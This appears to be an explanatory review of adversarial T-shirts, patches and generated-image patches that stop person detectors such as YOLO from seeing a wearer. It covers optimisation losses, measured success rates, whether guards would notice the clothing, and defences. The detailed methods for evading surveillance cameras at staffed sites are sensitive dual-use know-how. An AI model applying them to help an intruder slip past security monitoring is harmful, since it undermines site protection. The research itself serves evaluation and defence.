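# Conspicuous and Naturalistic Adversarial Clothing: What Detectors Miss and What Guards and Camera Operators See

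## What adversarial clothing is and who might be looking at it

Adversarial clothing is printed with a pattern computed to stop a machine-learning detector from recognizing the wearer as a person. The idea grew out of work on surveillance cameras. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, showed that a person could avoid detection by holding a small printed board in front of the body, and they warned that intruders might use this method. Other researchers then put similar patterns on T-shirts, and later on whole outfits.

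Many of these patterns are garish, so a pattern that hides an intruder from software might also draw a guard's attention. For anyone who runs a staffed site, such as a nuclear facility, this raises the question of whether the pattern helps or hurts the intruder. Some papers assume that it hurts. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) wrote that attackers in flamboyant patterns are "likely to get caught before being able to carry out the attack". They gave this as a reason for designing better-looking patterns but did not test it. Whether it is true depends on who is looking, what prompted them to look, and how often the software misses the wearer. The software's miss rate is the easiest of these to measure.

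### From picture to alarm

A person detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, does this in a single pass. Its layers shrink the image to a coarse grid, and the model outputs five candidate boxes for each cell. Each candidate has a position, a width and a height, a probability that the box contains any object (the "objectness" score), and a score for each kind of object the model can recognize. Most candidates score close to zero. The system discards those below a set threshold, merges boxes that overlap heavily, and treats the rest as detections. A surveillance system then applies its own rule, such as raising an alarm when a person box appears in a certain zone at a certain hour.

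If the threshold is 0.4 and the box around an intruder scores 0.35, no alarm sounds, even though the model put a fairly good box in the right place. So the pattern has to lower the score below the threshold, but it doesn't have to make the wearer blend into the background.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights until its output matches a set of labelled pictures. The attack runs the same machinery the other way, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture. Thys and colleagues began with a square of random colours, pasted it digitally onto people in photographs, ran the detector and recorded the highest objectness score. They then worked backwards through the network to find how each pixel of the square should change to bring that score down, and repeated the step many times over. A real print gets tilted, blurred and badly lit, so they also varied rotation, size, brightness,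 contrast and noise at random along the way. The quantity they minimised was

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

Here L_obj is the highest objectness score, L_tv penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, and L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The factors α and β weight the two penalties. No term accounts for how a person would interpret the picture, which largely explains why the early patterns looked so strange. Adding such a term narrows the choice of patterns and may weaken the attack.

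The method also needs the detector's internals. An attacker who doesn't know which model a site runs has to compute the pattern against some other model and hope it also works on the site's model.

### Counting the misses

Papers report the strength of a pattern in several ways, and a made-up example shows how they relate. Suppose a detector is run on ten photographs, each showing a different person in an adversarial shirt. It returns six boxes, scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35. The box scored 0.45 contains a coat stand, and the other five each contain a different person.

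With the threshold at 0.5, the detector finds three of the ten people. Recall, the share of people found, is 30%, and the attack success rate, the share missed, is 70%. With the same shirt and photographs but a threshold of 0.3, the detector finds five people and also mistakes the coat stand for a person. Recall and attack success rate are then both 50%.

Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. To calculate it, we go down the list from the highest score and, each time a box correctly marks a person, record the share of boxes so far that are correct. Here the shares are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/6. The five people the detector never finds count as zero, so the mean over all ten is about 46%. A lower average precision means a stronger attack.

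A tester can then run the same ten photographs through a second detector that was not used to compute the pattern. If it finds eight people at a threshold of 0.5, the success rate drops from 70% to 20%, and the pattern transfers badly.

Papers measure an attack's success differently. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the share of people detected before the attack whom the detector then misses. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as a success when no person box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps the wearer's box by more than half. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which builds camouflage clothing out of small computed tiles, reports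 a success rate of 97.5% and a recall of 2.5%, which are two ways of stating the same result.

Thys and colleagues' best patch cut recall from 100% to 26% at a threshold of 0.4, which they interpreted as the share of alarms a surveillance system would still raise. That interpretation needs some care, because they used the detector's own output on the untouched photographs as the answer key, which made the starting recall 100% by definition. A patch of random noise also lowered recall to 87%, so part of the drop comes from simply covering the body.

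More importantly, a published success rate on single photographs doesn't show how likely an intruder is to go undetected, because a walk past a camera produces many frames. If the 97.5% from *AdvTiles* held for each frame independently, the chance of getting through 100 frames without a detection would be 0.975 to the power of 100, or about 8%. The true chance would be higher because neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so misses come in runs. The chance of avoiding an alarm would be higher still if the system waited for several detections in a row to reduce false alarms.

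Success rates are also hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues tested the 2019 patch method against a newer detector, using a computer-rendered figure seen from many directions. The method's success rate was 12.6%, compared with 12.8% for unoptimised random camouflage. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) argue that success rates taken from video frames can't be compared fairly, because pose, lighting and patch position change between recordings. To keep these constant, they used cardboard cut-outs of celebrities with a screen on the chest.

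In the same paper, the 2019 patch brought average precision down to 25% on YOLOv2, the model it was computed against. Average precision stayed at 73% on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, and at 81% on the largest of five YOLOv5 models. Bagley and colleagues also tested transfer with their physical set-up and found it too weak to report. These results offer only limited reassurance to a site whose detector an attacker can't identify, because in digital tests by Wang and colleagues, a pattern computed against one detector had success rates of between 63% and 97% on three others.

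### Patches and textures

An adversarial patch covers part of the body, typically as a rectangle on the chest, and works while the wearer faces the camera. An adversarial texture covers the whole garment and is meant to work from the side and from behind as well.

A texture also tends to be a stronger attack than a patch. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured an undefended Faster R-CNN's average precision at 96% on clean photographs, 37% against a patch and 0.2% against a texture. The patch result comes from photographs and the texture result from rendered people, so coverage doesn't account for the whole gap.

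Those numbers are for an undefended detector. The 2026 paper proposes a filter that blurs regions with unusually strong local contrast, and pairs it with a detector trained to withstand small disturbances. Together they restored average precision to 88% against the patch and 70% against the texture, even when the attacker computed the pattern with full knowledge of the defence. On videos of real people in clothes designed to beat the undefended detector, average precision was 100%.

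Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, had published a less encouraging result the year before. They optimised one shirt and one pair of trousers against a collection of defended detectors at once, and the outfit beat each of nine defences in more than 64% of physical test images. A defence seems to hold up far better when the attacker hasn't planned for it.

### What "natural" can mean

Since the patterns looked odd, researchers began to make what they call natural ones. The word covers at least three different things.

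"Naturalistic" can mean that the patch looks like a real picture. Hu and colleagues use the word this way in their 2021 paper, where they search only among images that a pretrained image generator can produce, so that the patch looks like, say, a recognisable dog.

It can also mean that the garment looks like something people wear. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, give the example of a dog's head that looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when repeated all over it, even though the picture is equally realistic in both cases. They chose camouflage prints because many everyday clothes already have them.

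It can also mean that the wearer fits the place. Camouflage trousers attract no comment in a shopping street, but they might in a corridor where everybody else is wearing a white coat. This is surely the sense that counts for a guarded site, and researchers have studied it least.

The closest evidence is a study of cars. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 126 people to rate simulated vehicles covered in adversarial patterns. The ratings depended on which picture the pattern imitated. Replacing a bird with a cat made one attack look 8% more natural, and this seemed to be partly because of how the picture related to the vehicle. Distance, angle and light changed the ratings by up to 35%. The background made no significant difference, but the study used only two backgrounds, neither of them a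 guarded site, so it would be a stretch to conclude that place doesn't matter for a person in a restricted building.

Li and colleagues also examined 20 papers that claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy. Eleven based the claim on a close resemblance to natural images, and eleven reported no experiment to support it (a paper could be in both groups). The practice continues in *AdvTiles*, which claims "a natural camouflage appearance" but whose reported experiments measure detectors, not people's reactions to the clothes.

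Even a convincing naturalness rating would not establish whether clothing is conspicuous or suspicious. Raters have been told to look at the clothing, whereas conspicuousness is how readily it catches the eye of someone who hasn't. The survey by Wei and colleagues uses a similar idea when it defines stealthiness as not being easily noticed by an observer. Suspicion is the further judgement that what one has noticed calls for action. Natural clothing can be conspicuous without being suspicious, as a football shirt in team colours is in most places. It can also be suspicious because of where and when it is worn, such as a plain dark jacket on someone inside a fenced-off site at three in the morning.

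### The people who might be looking

Adversarial patterns work on software. As Zhang and colleagues remarked in 2026, a print on clothing hardly interferes with people's ability to see and identify the wearer. Anyone who looks sees a person in a peculiar shirt, but whether anyone looks varies, and so does what they are trying to find out.

A guard on the spot has the best view. The guard sees the wearer at full size and in motion, can compare them with everyone else nearby, and can walk over and ask a question. But distance and darkness limit what the guard can see, and a guard can only be in one place at a time.

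An operator watching live screens covers far more ground but sees much less detail. The wearer may be a small figure in one of many video feeds, and the operator may be busy with something else. People focused on one task can fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. An operator may therefore miss even a loud pattern.

The person who checks alarm clips has a narrower job. When a detector or sensor goes off, the system brings up a few seconds of video, and the checker decides whether it shows an intruder, a colleague or a fox. They know where to look and expect that something might be there, so they would be very unlikely to miss strange clothing if the clip reached them.

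Someone may also review the recordings after a theft or discrepancy is discovered, too late to stop the intrusion. This reviewer has time and can replay the footage, and a distinctive outfit may make it much easier to follow one person from camera to camera. If the reviewer searches the archive with the same detector that missed the wearer during the intrusion, the search may well miss them again.

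These observers work under two arrangements. In alarm-triggered viewing, a person sees the camera picture only after a detector or sensor has raised an alarm. In independent observation, people patrol or watch live screens whether or not there has been an alarm. The arrangement determines whether the look of the clothing can matter. Suppose the camera software is the only source of alarms and misses the wearer on seven passes out of ten. Under alarm-triggered viewing, the person checking alarms gets three clips, and the look of the shirt has no effect on the other seven passes. Under independent observation, the guard or operator has a chance to notice the wearer on all ten, and a loud pattern might improve that chance.

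Few real sites would rely entirely on people watching or entirely on automatic alarms. A patrol may pass through an area that otherwise relies on alarms, and operators may watch some cameras live and leave others to the software. An alarm may also come from a fence sensor, which responds to movement, or a door contact, which responds to the door opening. A printed pattern has no effect on either. If one of them brings up the camera picture, the person checking the alarm sees the wearer in full, whatever score the person detector gave.

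## The first printed patches and T-shirts, 2019 to 2020

Three early designs gave adversarial clothing its reputation for looking odd. Thys and colleagues made a cardboard patch, a team from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab made a T-shirt, and a team from the University of Maryland and Facebook AI made a set of sweatshirts. All three teams wanted to know whether a pattern that fooled a detector in simulation would also fool it with a real person in front of a real camera.

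### The cardboard patch

The patch was a colourful print about 40 cm square. Thys and colleagues tried lowering YOLOv2's objectness score, its score for "person", or the product of the two. Lowering objectness worked best and produced the patch that cut recall to 26%. Lowering the product cut recall to 39%, while lowering only the person score left it at 78%, not much better than the 87% for random noise.

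Attacks on the person score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch computed from the product of the scores looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch would still avoid triggering an alarm for people, but Thys and colleagues noted that it transfers less well to a detector not trained to recognise teddy bears.

All these figures come from patches pasted digitally onto photographs. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch. They reported that it seemed to work "quite well" and that holding it in the right position was important, but they gave no success rate. Synced (2019) described their two-minute video, in which a person displaying the patch becomes undetectable. The video shows that the patch can work, but a site can't use it to estimate how often it would.

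Thys and colleagues predicted at the end of their paper that, with a good simulation of clothing, someone could design a T-shirt print that made its wearer "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras", at least those running YOLO.

### The T-shirt

The 2019 cardboard patch worked poorly when printed on a T-shirt. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recomputed the patch with their own training footage, printed it on a shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

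They blamed the cloth. A rigid board can tilt, turn or move away from the camera, and simple geometry describes all of that, but a shirt also creases and stretches as its wearer walks. To measure this, the team filmed a person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software found the corners of the squares in each frame and matched them between frames, which showed how far each of those points on the cloth had moved. A standard method called a thin plate spline then estimated the movement of the cloth in between. For a point with coordinates (x, y), the shift in one direction is

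Δ(x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ·U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

and rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. The sum adds the local bends, and the program chooses the coefficients so that the corners land as nearly as possible where the camera saw them.

The optimisation pasted a candidate pattern onto the shirt in each training frame, warped it in this way, and varied the lighting and viewpoint. It then adjusted the pattern to lower YOLOv2's highest person score. Xu and colleagues kept a smoothness penalty but dropped the penalty for unprintable colours, which they found hard to weight. Instead, they fitted a model of how screen colours come out in print and applied it to the pattern during the optimisation.

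For the physical test, Xu and colleagues recorded 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer, as reported in the final version of their paper.

| Pattern on the shirt | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | All real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch, recomputed | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
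| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

With the cloth model, the success rate was 10 percentage points lower in real indoor footage than in simulation, and 27 points lower outdoors, where the light varies more. For a shirt computed against Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 61% in simulation to 47% in real footage. VentureBeat reported higher numbers for YOLOv2, 79% in simulation and 63% in the real world, which came from the first preprint and its 10 physical test videos.

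Even the final success rates would probably be lower at a guarded site. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, against 0.4 in the 2019 patch study, which made misses more likely. The success rate dropped sharply once the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, and beyond about seven metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, the rate was 32%. Clutter and crowds mattered less, with success rates of 73% in a busy office and 54% at a crossroads.

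The shirts also rarely worked against a detector they weren't designed for. In simulation, a shirt designed to fool either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. The team then optimized a single pattern against both, giving most of the weight to whichever detector it was fooling less at the time. This pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 53% of simulated frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%, which was less often than patterns designed for each detector alone.

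### The sweatshirts

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) criticized the 2019 patch study for not quantifying performance. This criticism is fair for the filmed test but not for the digital one. Their own study covered more detectors and included more controls.

They started from the reason detectors are hard to fool. Hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap one person, and if a pattern defeats only the highest-scoring box, the next best takes its place. So Wu and colleagues penalised every box at once:

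L = Σ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Here sᵢ is the raw score of box i, and a positive score means that the detector registers an object there. A box scoring 2 adds 9 to the total, a box scoring 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The most confident boxes therefore influence the optimisation most, and boxes already well below the threshold have no influence. Wu and colleagues added a small smoothness penalty, and for some patterns they summed the loss over two or three detectors.

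In simulation, the best pattern cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 64% to 11%. A plain grey patch cut it to 48%, which is roughly the effect of covering the chest. The best pattern also cut one version of Faster R-CNN from 82% to 22%, although the optimisation had never used that detector. It transferred much better than the patterns of Xu and colleagues, but the two teams used different measures and training images, so the gap is hard to interpret.

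The team then printed posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations. The patterns still worked, but less well than in simulation. To find out why, Wu and colleagues photographed what they called paper dolls, which were printed photographs of people with small printed patches laid on top. This removed fabric and full-size printing from the experiment, yet the patches did only slightly better than on the posters. The team concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's pixelation, compression and image processing.

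The last test used 360 photographs of a person wearing the sweatshirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with a pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded about half the time against that detector. They worked less well against other detectors, and most of the good transfer seen in simulation was lost on cloth. Average precision fell further than the success rate suggests, because when the detector did find a person, it often drew several partial boxes instead of one complete box.

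Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, which had helped with the T-shirt, but found that they made the patterns worse. Xu and colleagues had fitted their warps to the movement of a real shirt, whereas Wu and colleagues applied random crumpling, which they suspected made the optimisation too difficult. I think realistic creases help and arbitrary ones hurt, though nobody in these papers compared the two directly.

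### Why the patterns look strange

All three teams minimised a detector score plus one or two mild penalties. Wu and colleagues' patch had more than 100,000 adjustable colour values, and very few combinations of them look like a picture of something. A recognisable face, for example, needs its eyes, nose and mouth in the right arrangement. The smoothness penalty removes speckle but leaves blobs, and the penalty for unprintable colours still allows bright orange next to turquoise.

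The teams added these penalties so that the patterns would survive printing and photography, not to please human viewers. The smoothness penalty also made one attack slightly stronger. In a supplement, Wu and colleagues reported that the pattern cut a Faster R-CNN model's average precision from 79% to 24.5% with the penalty and to 26.9% without it.

An optimiser would produce a recognisable picture if such pictures beat detectors, but the controls suggest that ordinary pictures don't. Against the same model, crops from photographs of a cat and a dog left average precision at 51%, while plain grey left it at 46%. Nobody had searched for a recognisable picture that works, so one may exist, but a search that starts from random colours and follows the score isn't directed towards recognisable pictures.

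Wu and colleagues noticed shapes like people and umbrellas in their best YOLOv2 pattern, and thought it resembled Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, so they tested a crop of the painting. It left YOLOv2's average precision at 43%, while the computed pattern cut it to 11%. The computed pattern also performed poorly when they held it upside down in the poster test, although its colours and shapes were exactly the same. YOLOv2 therefore responds to something other than the general look that a person notices.

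In a KU Leuven statement reprinted in Ventas de Seguridad's *Researchers manage to make themselves invisible to Artificial Intelligence cameras*, Goedemé said, "we don't know exactly why this particular pattern can fool YOLO." The loss explains why the patterns don't look like ordinary pictures, but not why one arrangement of blobs works and another fails.

Researchers still describe the problem in much the same way. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *VFACamou* that pursuing attack strength gives many textures unnatural fine detail or colours that clash with the surroundings, and that people easily notice them. To address this, they include appearance in the loss, penalising colours that stray from a military camouflage palette.

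### What the designers said about human observers

Thys and colleagues don't consider whether a person might see an intruder holding the board. Goedemé's comments in the KU Leuven statement suggest why. He explained that smart cameras raise the alarm by themselves, and that the guard's old job of staring at screens for hours was "becoming a thing of the past". If guards look at the footage only after an alarm, the board's appearance hardly matters as long as it prevents the alarm.

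Xu and colleagues mention in the final version of their paper earlier attacks on rigid objects in camouflage or natural styles that "appear legitimate to human observers". They didn't attempt this for the shirt, which they described as a device for evading detectors and "not just" a fashion item. Their stated purpose was defensive. Towards Data Science's *Avoiding detection with adversarial t-shirts* quotes one of them, Xue Lin, as saying that the goal was secure systems and the first step was to "benchmark their vulnerabilities".

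Wu and colleagues listed five goals for a pattern: it should work on many people and scenes, on several detectors, on detectors trained with different data, under changing viewing conditions, and in print. Looking normal was not among them, though they joked about it on their project page, University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), which advertises "this stylish pullover" as a way to keep warm in the office.

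In a *New Yorker* article of March 2020, quoted in MetaFilter's *Invisibility Cloak* (2020), John Seabrook described Tom Goldstein, one of the Maryland researchers, pulling on one of the sweatshirts, a glossy one with "garish colors in formless shapes" that made him "impossible to miss". The description fits the idea that a loud pattern gives its wearer away, but it is little evidence of how an operator watching screens would react. Seabrook was in Goldstein's office, writing about clothes that confuse surveillance systems, and watched him put the sweatshirt on. None of the three teams tested whether camera operators noticed their designs.

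The 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage against the newer YOLOv5 detector. Wang and colleagues raised the patch's success rate against YOLOv5 to 62% in simulation by repeating the pattern across the whole outfit.

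## Patches drawn from an image generator

Wu and colleagues found that ordinary pictures of a cat and a dog hid people no better than plain grey. In 2021, Hu and colleagues searched for the rare pictures that do better, using an image generator, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Most of their patches show a dog, and the best dog patches hide people from a detector far better than grey does.

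### Searching the generator's input

The 2019 patch began as a square of random colours, and the optimiser could change any of them. Hu and colleagues let the optimiser change only the generator's input. Their main generator, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its developers trained it alongside a second model that scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph, and they adjusted the generator until its pictures scored well. BigGAN generates a picture from a category, such as "dog", and a list of 120 numbers, and changing the numbers produces a different dog.

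If z is the list and G is the generator, the patch is P = G(z), and the search minimises

L = L_det + λ·L_tv

To get L_det, the program pastes the patch onto people in photographs and runs the detector. It multiplies each box's objectness score by its score for "person", takes the highest product in each photograph, and averages these over the photographs. L_tv is the same kind of smoothness penalty Thys and colleagues used, weighted by λ. The program then works backwards through the detector and the generator to find how each of the 120 numbers should change. The weights of both models stay fixed.

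A picture from this generator has 49,152 colour values, so 120 numbers can reach only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. What they reach tends to look realistic as long as the numbers resemble the ones the generator received in training. Those came from a bell curve centred on zero, with about 95% of values between −2 and 2. Further out, the pictures become less reliable. Hu and colleagues therefore set a bound, τ, and after each step they pulled back any number that had crossed it:

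zᵢ ← min(max(zᵢ, −τ), τ)

For example, if τ is 2, a step that would take a number to 2.7 sets it to 2 instead. A smaller τ keeps the picture more realistic but gives the search fewer pictures to choose from. Most of the published patches were made with a bound far wider than the training range, which would have ruled out only extreme inputs. The pictures therefore probably stayed dog-like in large part because the category was fixed.

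### What the restriction cost

Hu and colleagues computed a separate patch against each of six detectors and tested the patches digitally on the same photographs. The table shows the average precision that remained, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. As in the 2019 study, the detector's output on the untouched photographs served as the ground truth.

| Detector | Generated patch computed against it | 2019 patch | Plain grey |
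|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 2.13% | 72.66% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 22.51% | 74.17% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 8.74% | 67.52% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 12.89% | 66.52% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 3.25% | 64.74% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 39.41% | 61.54% |

The generated patches beat the grey patch easily on the YOLO detectors and by 19 points on Faster R-CNN. But the 2019 patch was stronger in every row, even though Thys and colleagues had computed it against YOLOv2 alone and each generated patch was tested on the detector it was made for. These numbers are best compared with one another, not with those in other papers. In the tests by Bagley and colleagues, for example, the 2019 patch left Faster R-CNN's average precision at 73%.

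The results also depend on where the search starts. In *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu and colleagues report three runs against YOLOv4-tiny from different starting points, which averaged 15% with a standard deviation of more than 4 points. The 8.67% in the table therefore reflects a good run.

For the physical test, one person wore a printed shirt and stood next to someone in an ordinary one, about two metres from the camera. Both took small steps back and forth and from side to side. YOLOv4-tiny found the wearer in about 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% on a balcony and a grass field. It found the person in the ordinary shirt every time. In a harder test in the supplement, the wearer turned, and recall rose to 48% indoors and 82% outdoors. Two metres is very close for a surveillance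 camera, and the shirt would probably work less well from farther away.

### Whether realism has to cost strength

Two groups of 24 people judged how natural the pictures looked. The first group saw three generated patches mixed with 12 patterns by Thys and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and voted for every picture they thought looked natural. The paper gives results for four of the pictures. Two generated patches got 16 votes (66.7%) and 18 votes (75.0%), while a patch by Thys and colleagues got 2 (8.3%). A pattern by Wu and colleagues, who hadn't tried to make theirs look natural, got 12 (50.0%). With only 24 voters, chance could easily explain the difference between 12 and 16 votes, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 2 and 16.

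The second group saw six generated patches and six real photographs. All 24 people voted for the real dog photograph shown in the paper, and 15 (62.5%) voted for the generated patch beside it. Hu and colleagues acknowledged this gap and expected better generators to close it.

They were less hopeful about the patches' strength, writing that there is "inevitably a trade-off" between naturalness and attack performance. They made five patches whose inputs strayed different distances from zero and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural people found a patch, the more it lowered average precision. This supports the claim, but five patches are too few to confirm it, because the starting point alone shifts the result by several points.

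Part of the claim is simple logic. Let A be the set of pictures the generator can produce within the bound, and B the set of all pictures. Since A lies inside B,

min over B of L_det ≤ min over A of L_det

The best pattern of any kind is therefore at least as strong as the best realistic one. But the same holds for any restriction, even one that would hardly weaken an attack, such as requiring the top left pixel to be blue, so the inequality doesn't show how large the gap is. It also compares the best patterns that exist, which a search may not find.

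Hu and colleagues also gave a more substantial reason, which is that detectors trained on huge numbers of photographs learn to ignore most natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what they already ignore. This is probably right about typical pictures. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Diffusion to Confusion* that a generated picture left YOLOv2's average precision at 63% before any optimisation, while an optimised patch from the same generator left it at 12%. But an attacker needs only one exceptional picture, and the argument from training doesn't rule that out.

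The measured loss of attack strength from keeping patches realistic varies a lot. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) repeated the GAN search against YOLOv3-tiny with a tight bound and a loose one. Average precision was 23% with the tight bound and 13% with the loose one, but the patches from the loose one looked visibly unrealistic. Against YOLOv3, the supplement to *DAP* reports 53% for a tight bound, 48% for a medium one and 50% for a loose one. The loose bound allows every picture that the medium one allows, so its best patch can't be worse, but the search failed to find it.

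### Narrowing the gap

If searches often miss the best pattern, a restriction that makes searching easier can produce a stronger attack. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, give a striking example. They assumed an attacker who can't see inside the detector but can submit pictures and read the confidence scores. Their program makes n random changes to the generator's input, measures the loss after each one, and uses the results to estimate which direction lowers it:

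z ← z − α·(1/(nσ))·Σ Lᵢ·εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a random change, σ sets its size, Lᵢ is the resulting loss, and α is the step size. Changes that lead to a high loss move the input in the opposite direction. The program also applies a bound like τ and adds a penalty when a separate image classifier doesn't recognise the intended category, because the patches otherwise tended to become abstract.

This search cut Tiny-YOLOv3's average precision to 23%. An evolutionary search that adjusted colours directly, with the same number of queries to the detector, got it no lower than 78%. The direct search had nearly 200,000 values to adjust, while the search through the generator had little more than a hundred. Adjusting colours directly can produce any pattern the generator can, so a pattern at least as strong must have been available, but the direct search found nothing close to that strength.

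Lapid and colleagues allowed each attack 110,000 queries and tested the patches only digitally. An intruder without access to the confidence scores from a site's detector couldn't run this search on it.

A richer generator also helps. Lin and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, guided by a written description. In each round of the search, the program adds some noise to the patch and removes it again, guided by the same description. This makes the patch more realistic, while the detector's score guides the search towards a stronger attack.

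Lin and colleagues' patch left YOLOv2's average precision at 11.6%, about the same as the GAN patch, but people found it much more natural. In side-by-side comparisons, participants preferred the new patches to those by Hu and colleagues 81% of the time. When Lin and colleagues dropped the written description from the search against YOLOv4-tiny, the patch lost its natural look. Average precision fell only from 8.45% to 8.21%, so realism had barely weakened the patch against that detector.

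Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that earlier methods produced weaker patches because they fixed the subject in advance. A search limited to dogs, for example, can't find a bird that works better. Their program starts from a description of a dog, but the model represents the word "dog" as a list of numbers, which the search can move towards other subjects. The search alternates between changing these numbers and changing the noise from which the model generates the picture, so the patch can change from one kind of animal to another while remaining a picture the generator might plausibly produce.

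Changing only the noise left YOLOv3's average precision at 57%, changing only the word left it at 33%, and changing both left it at 23%. In a separate test with fixed descriptions and larger pictures, a picture of a dog left average precision at 24%, and one of a field of sunflowers left it at 60%. The choice of subject made a bigger difference than the bound on the input did in the tests by Guesmi and colleagues.

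The *Diff-NAT* patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 4.37%, compared with 12.06% for the 2021 dog patch and 2.13% for the 2019 patch. The tests used the same collection of photographs but perhaps not the same patch size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the original gap had closed by 2026. Yan and colleagues also pasted their patches onto people in a set of CCTV images, where YOLOv4's average precision fell to 3.5%, compared with 5.9% for patches made by the 2021 method. Their physical evidence is thinner because they show photographs in which the detector misses people carrying the printed patch but don't count how often that happens.

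A larger patch can also make up for lost strength. Hu and colleagues' largest patch left YOLOv4-tiny's average precision at 1.6%, below the 3.25% for the 2019 patch at the usual size, while their smallest left it at 95%. A larger 2019 patch would presumably have been stronger too. Covering more of the body also makes clothing look less natural, since people give low naturalness ratings to a shirt with a generated picture repeated all over it.

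Realism can also be an advantage against software. Lin and colleagues tested a defence called Segment and Complete, which locates a patch in the image and removes it before the detector looks for people. With this defence, YOLOv2's average precision rose from 2.7% to 24.5% against the 2019 patch and from 12.1% to 16.3% against the GAN patch, but stayed at 11.6% against the diffusion patch. Of these three patches, the diffusion patch was the second most effective without the defence and the most effective with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the defence was trained on noise-like patches and so didn't recognise a natural-looking picture as an attack. A site that relies on software to spot adversarial patches should therefore test it on realistic ones.

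### Creases, and patches tied to a single picture

Cloth is a more serious problem for generated patches. Hu and colleagues simulated rotation, creases, blur and other distortions during the search, expecting this to make the patches more robust. When they used all the distortions at once, the patch left YOLOv4-tiny's average precision at 60%, not much below the 65% for a plain grey patch. They suspected that the generator's range of images was too limited to include one that would still work under every distortion.

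Guesmi and colleagues made this their main criticism. When they added simulated creases to a 2021 patch, YOLOv3-tiny's average precision rose from 10% to 69%. They also had trouble reproducing the natural look, as some of their runs with the same generator and category never produced a realistic picture.

Their alternative adjusts the colours directly but penalises the patch for straying from a chosen photograph. If P is the patch and N is the photograph, both written as lists of colour values, the extra term is

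L_sim = −cos²(P, N)

The cosine equals 1 when the two lists are proportional, so the term is lowest when the patch matches the photograph apart from overall brightness. Unlike a generator, the term lets every colour value change slightly, which gives the search more ways to compensate for folds. Without the term, the patch turned into conspicuous noise but lowered YOLOv3-tiny's average precision further, to 2.54% compared with 6.54% with the term.

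Creasing also weakened the new patch less, raising average precision only to 15.44%. However, the paper gives the same two figures, 6.54% and 15.44%, for two different patch sizes, and matches the smaller one to the size Hu and colleagues used. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage comes from the method rather than from a larger patch.

In 100 photographs of people holding printed patches, YOLOv3-tiny missed the person 75% of the time with the new patch and 30% with the 2021 kind. After the team crumpled the paper, the rates were 65% and 20%. The team made the 2021-style patches itself, and they may have been less effective than the originals. The difference is still large, and it is in the same direction as the results Hu and colleagues got with their own patches.

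*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, from Tan and colleagues' 2021 paper *Legitimate Adversarial Patches*, that starts from a cartoon and refines it in two stages, with limits on how far its edges and colours may change. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) calls these limits "indicators of rationality" and says they keep the patch similar to a cartoon.

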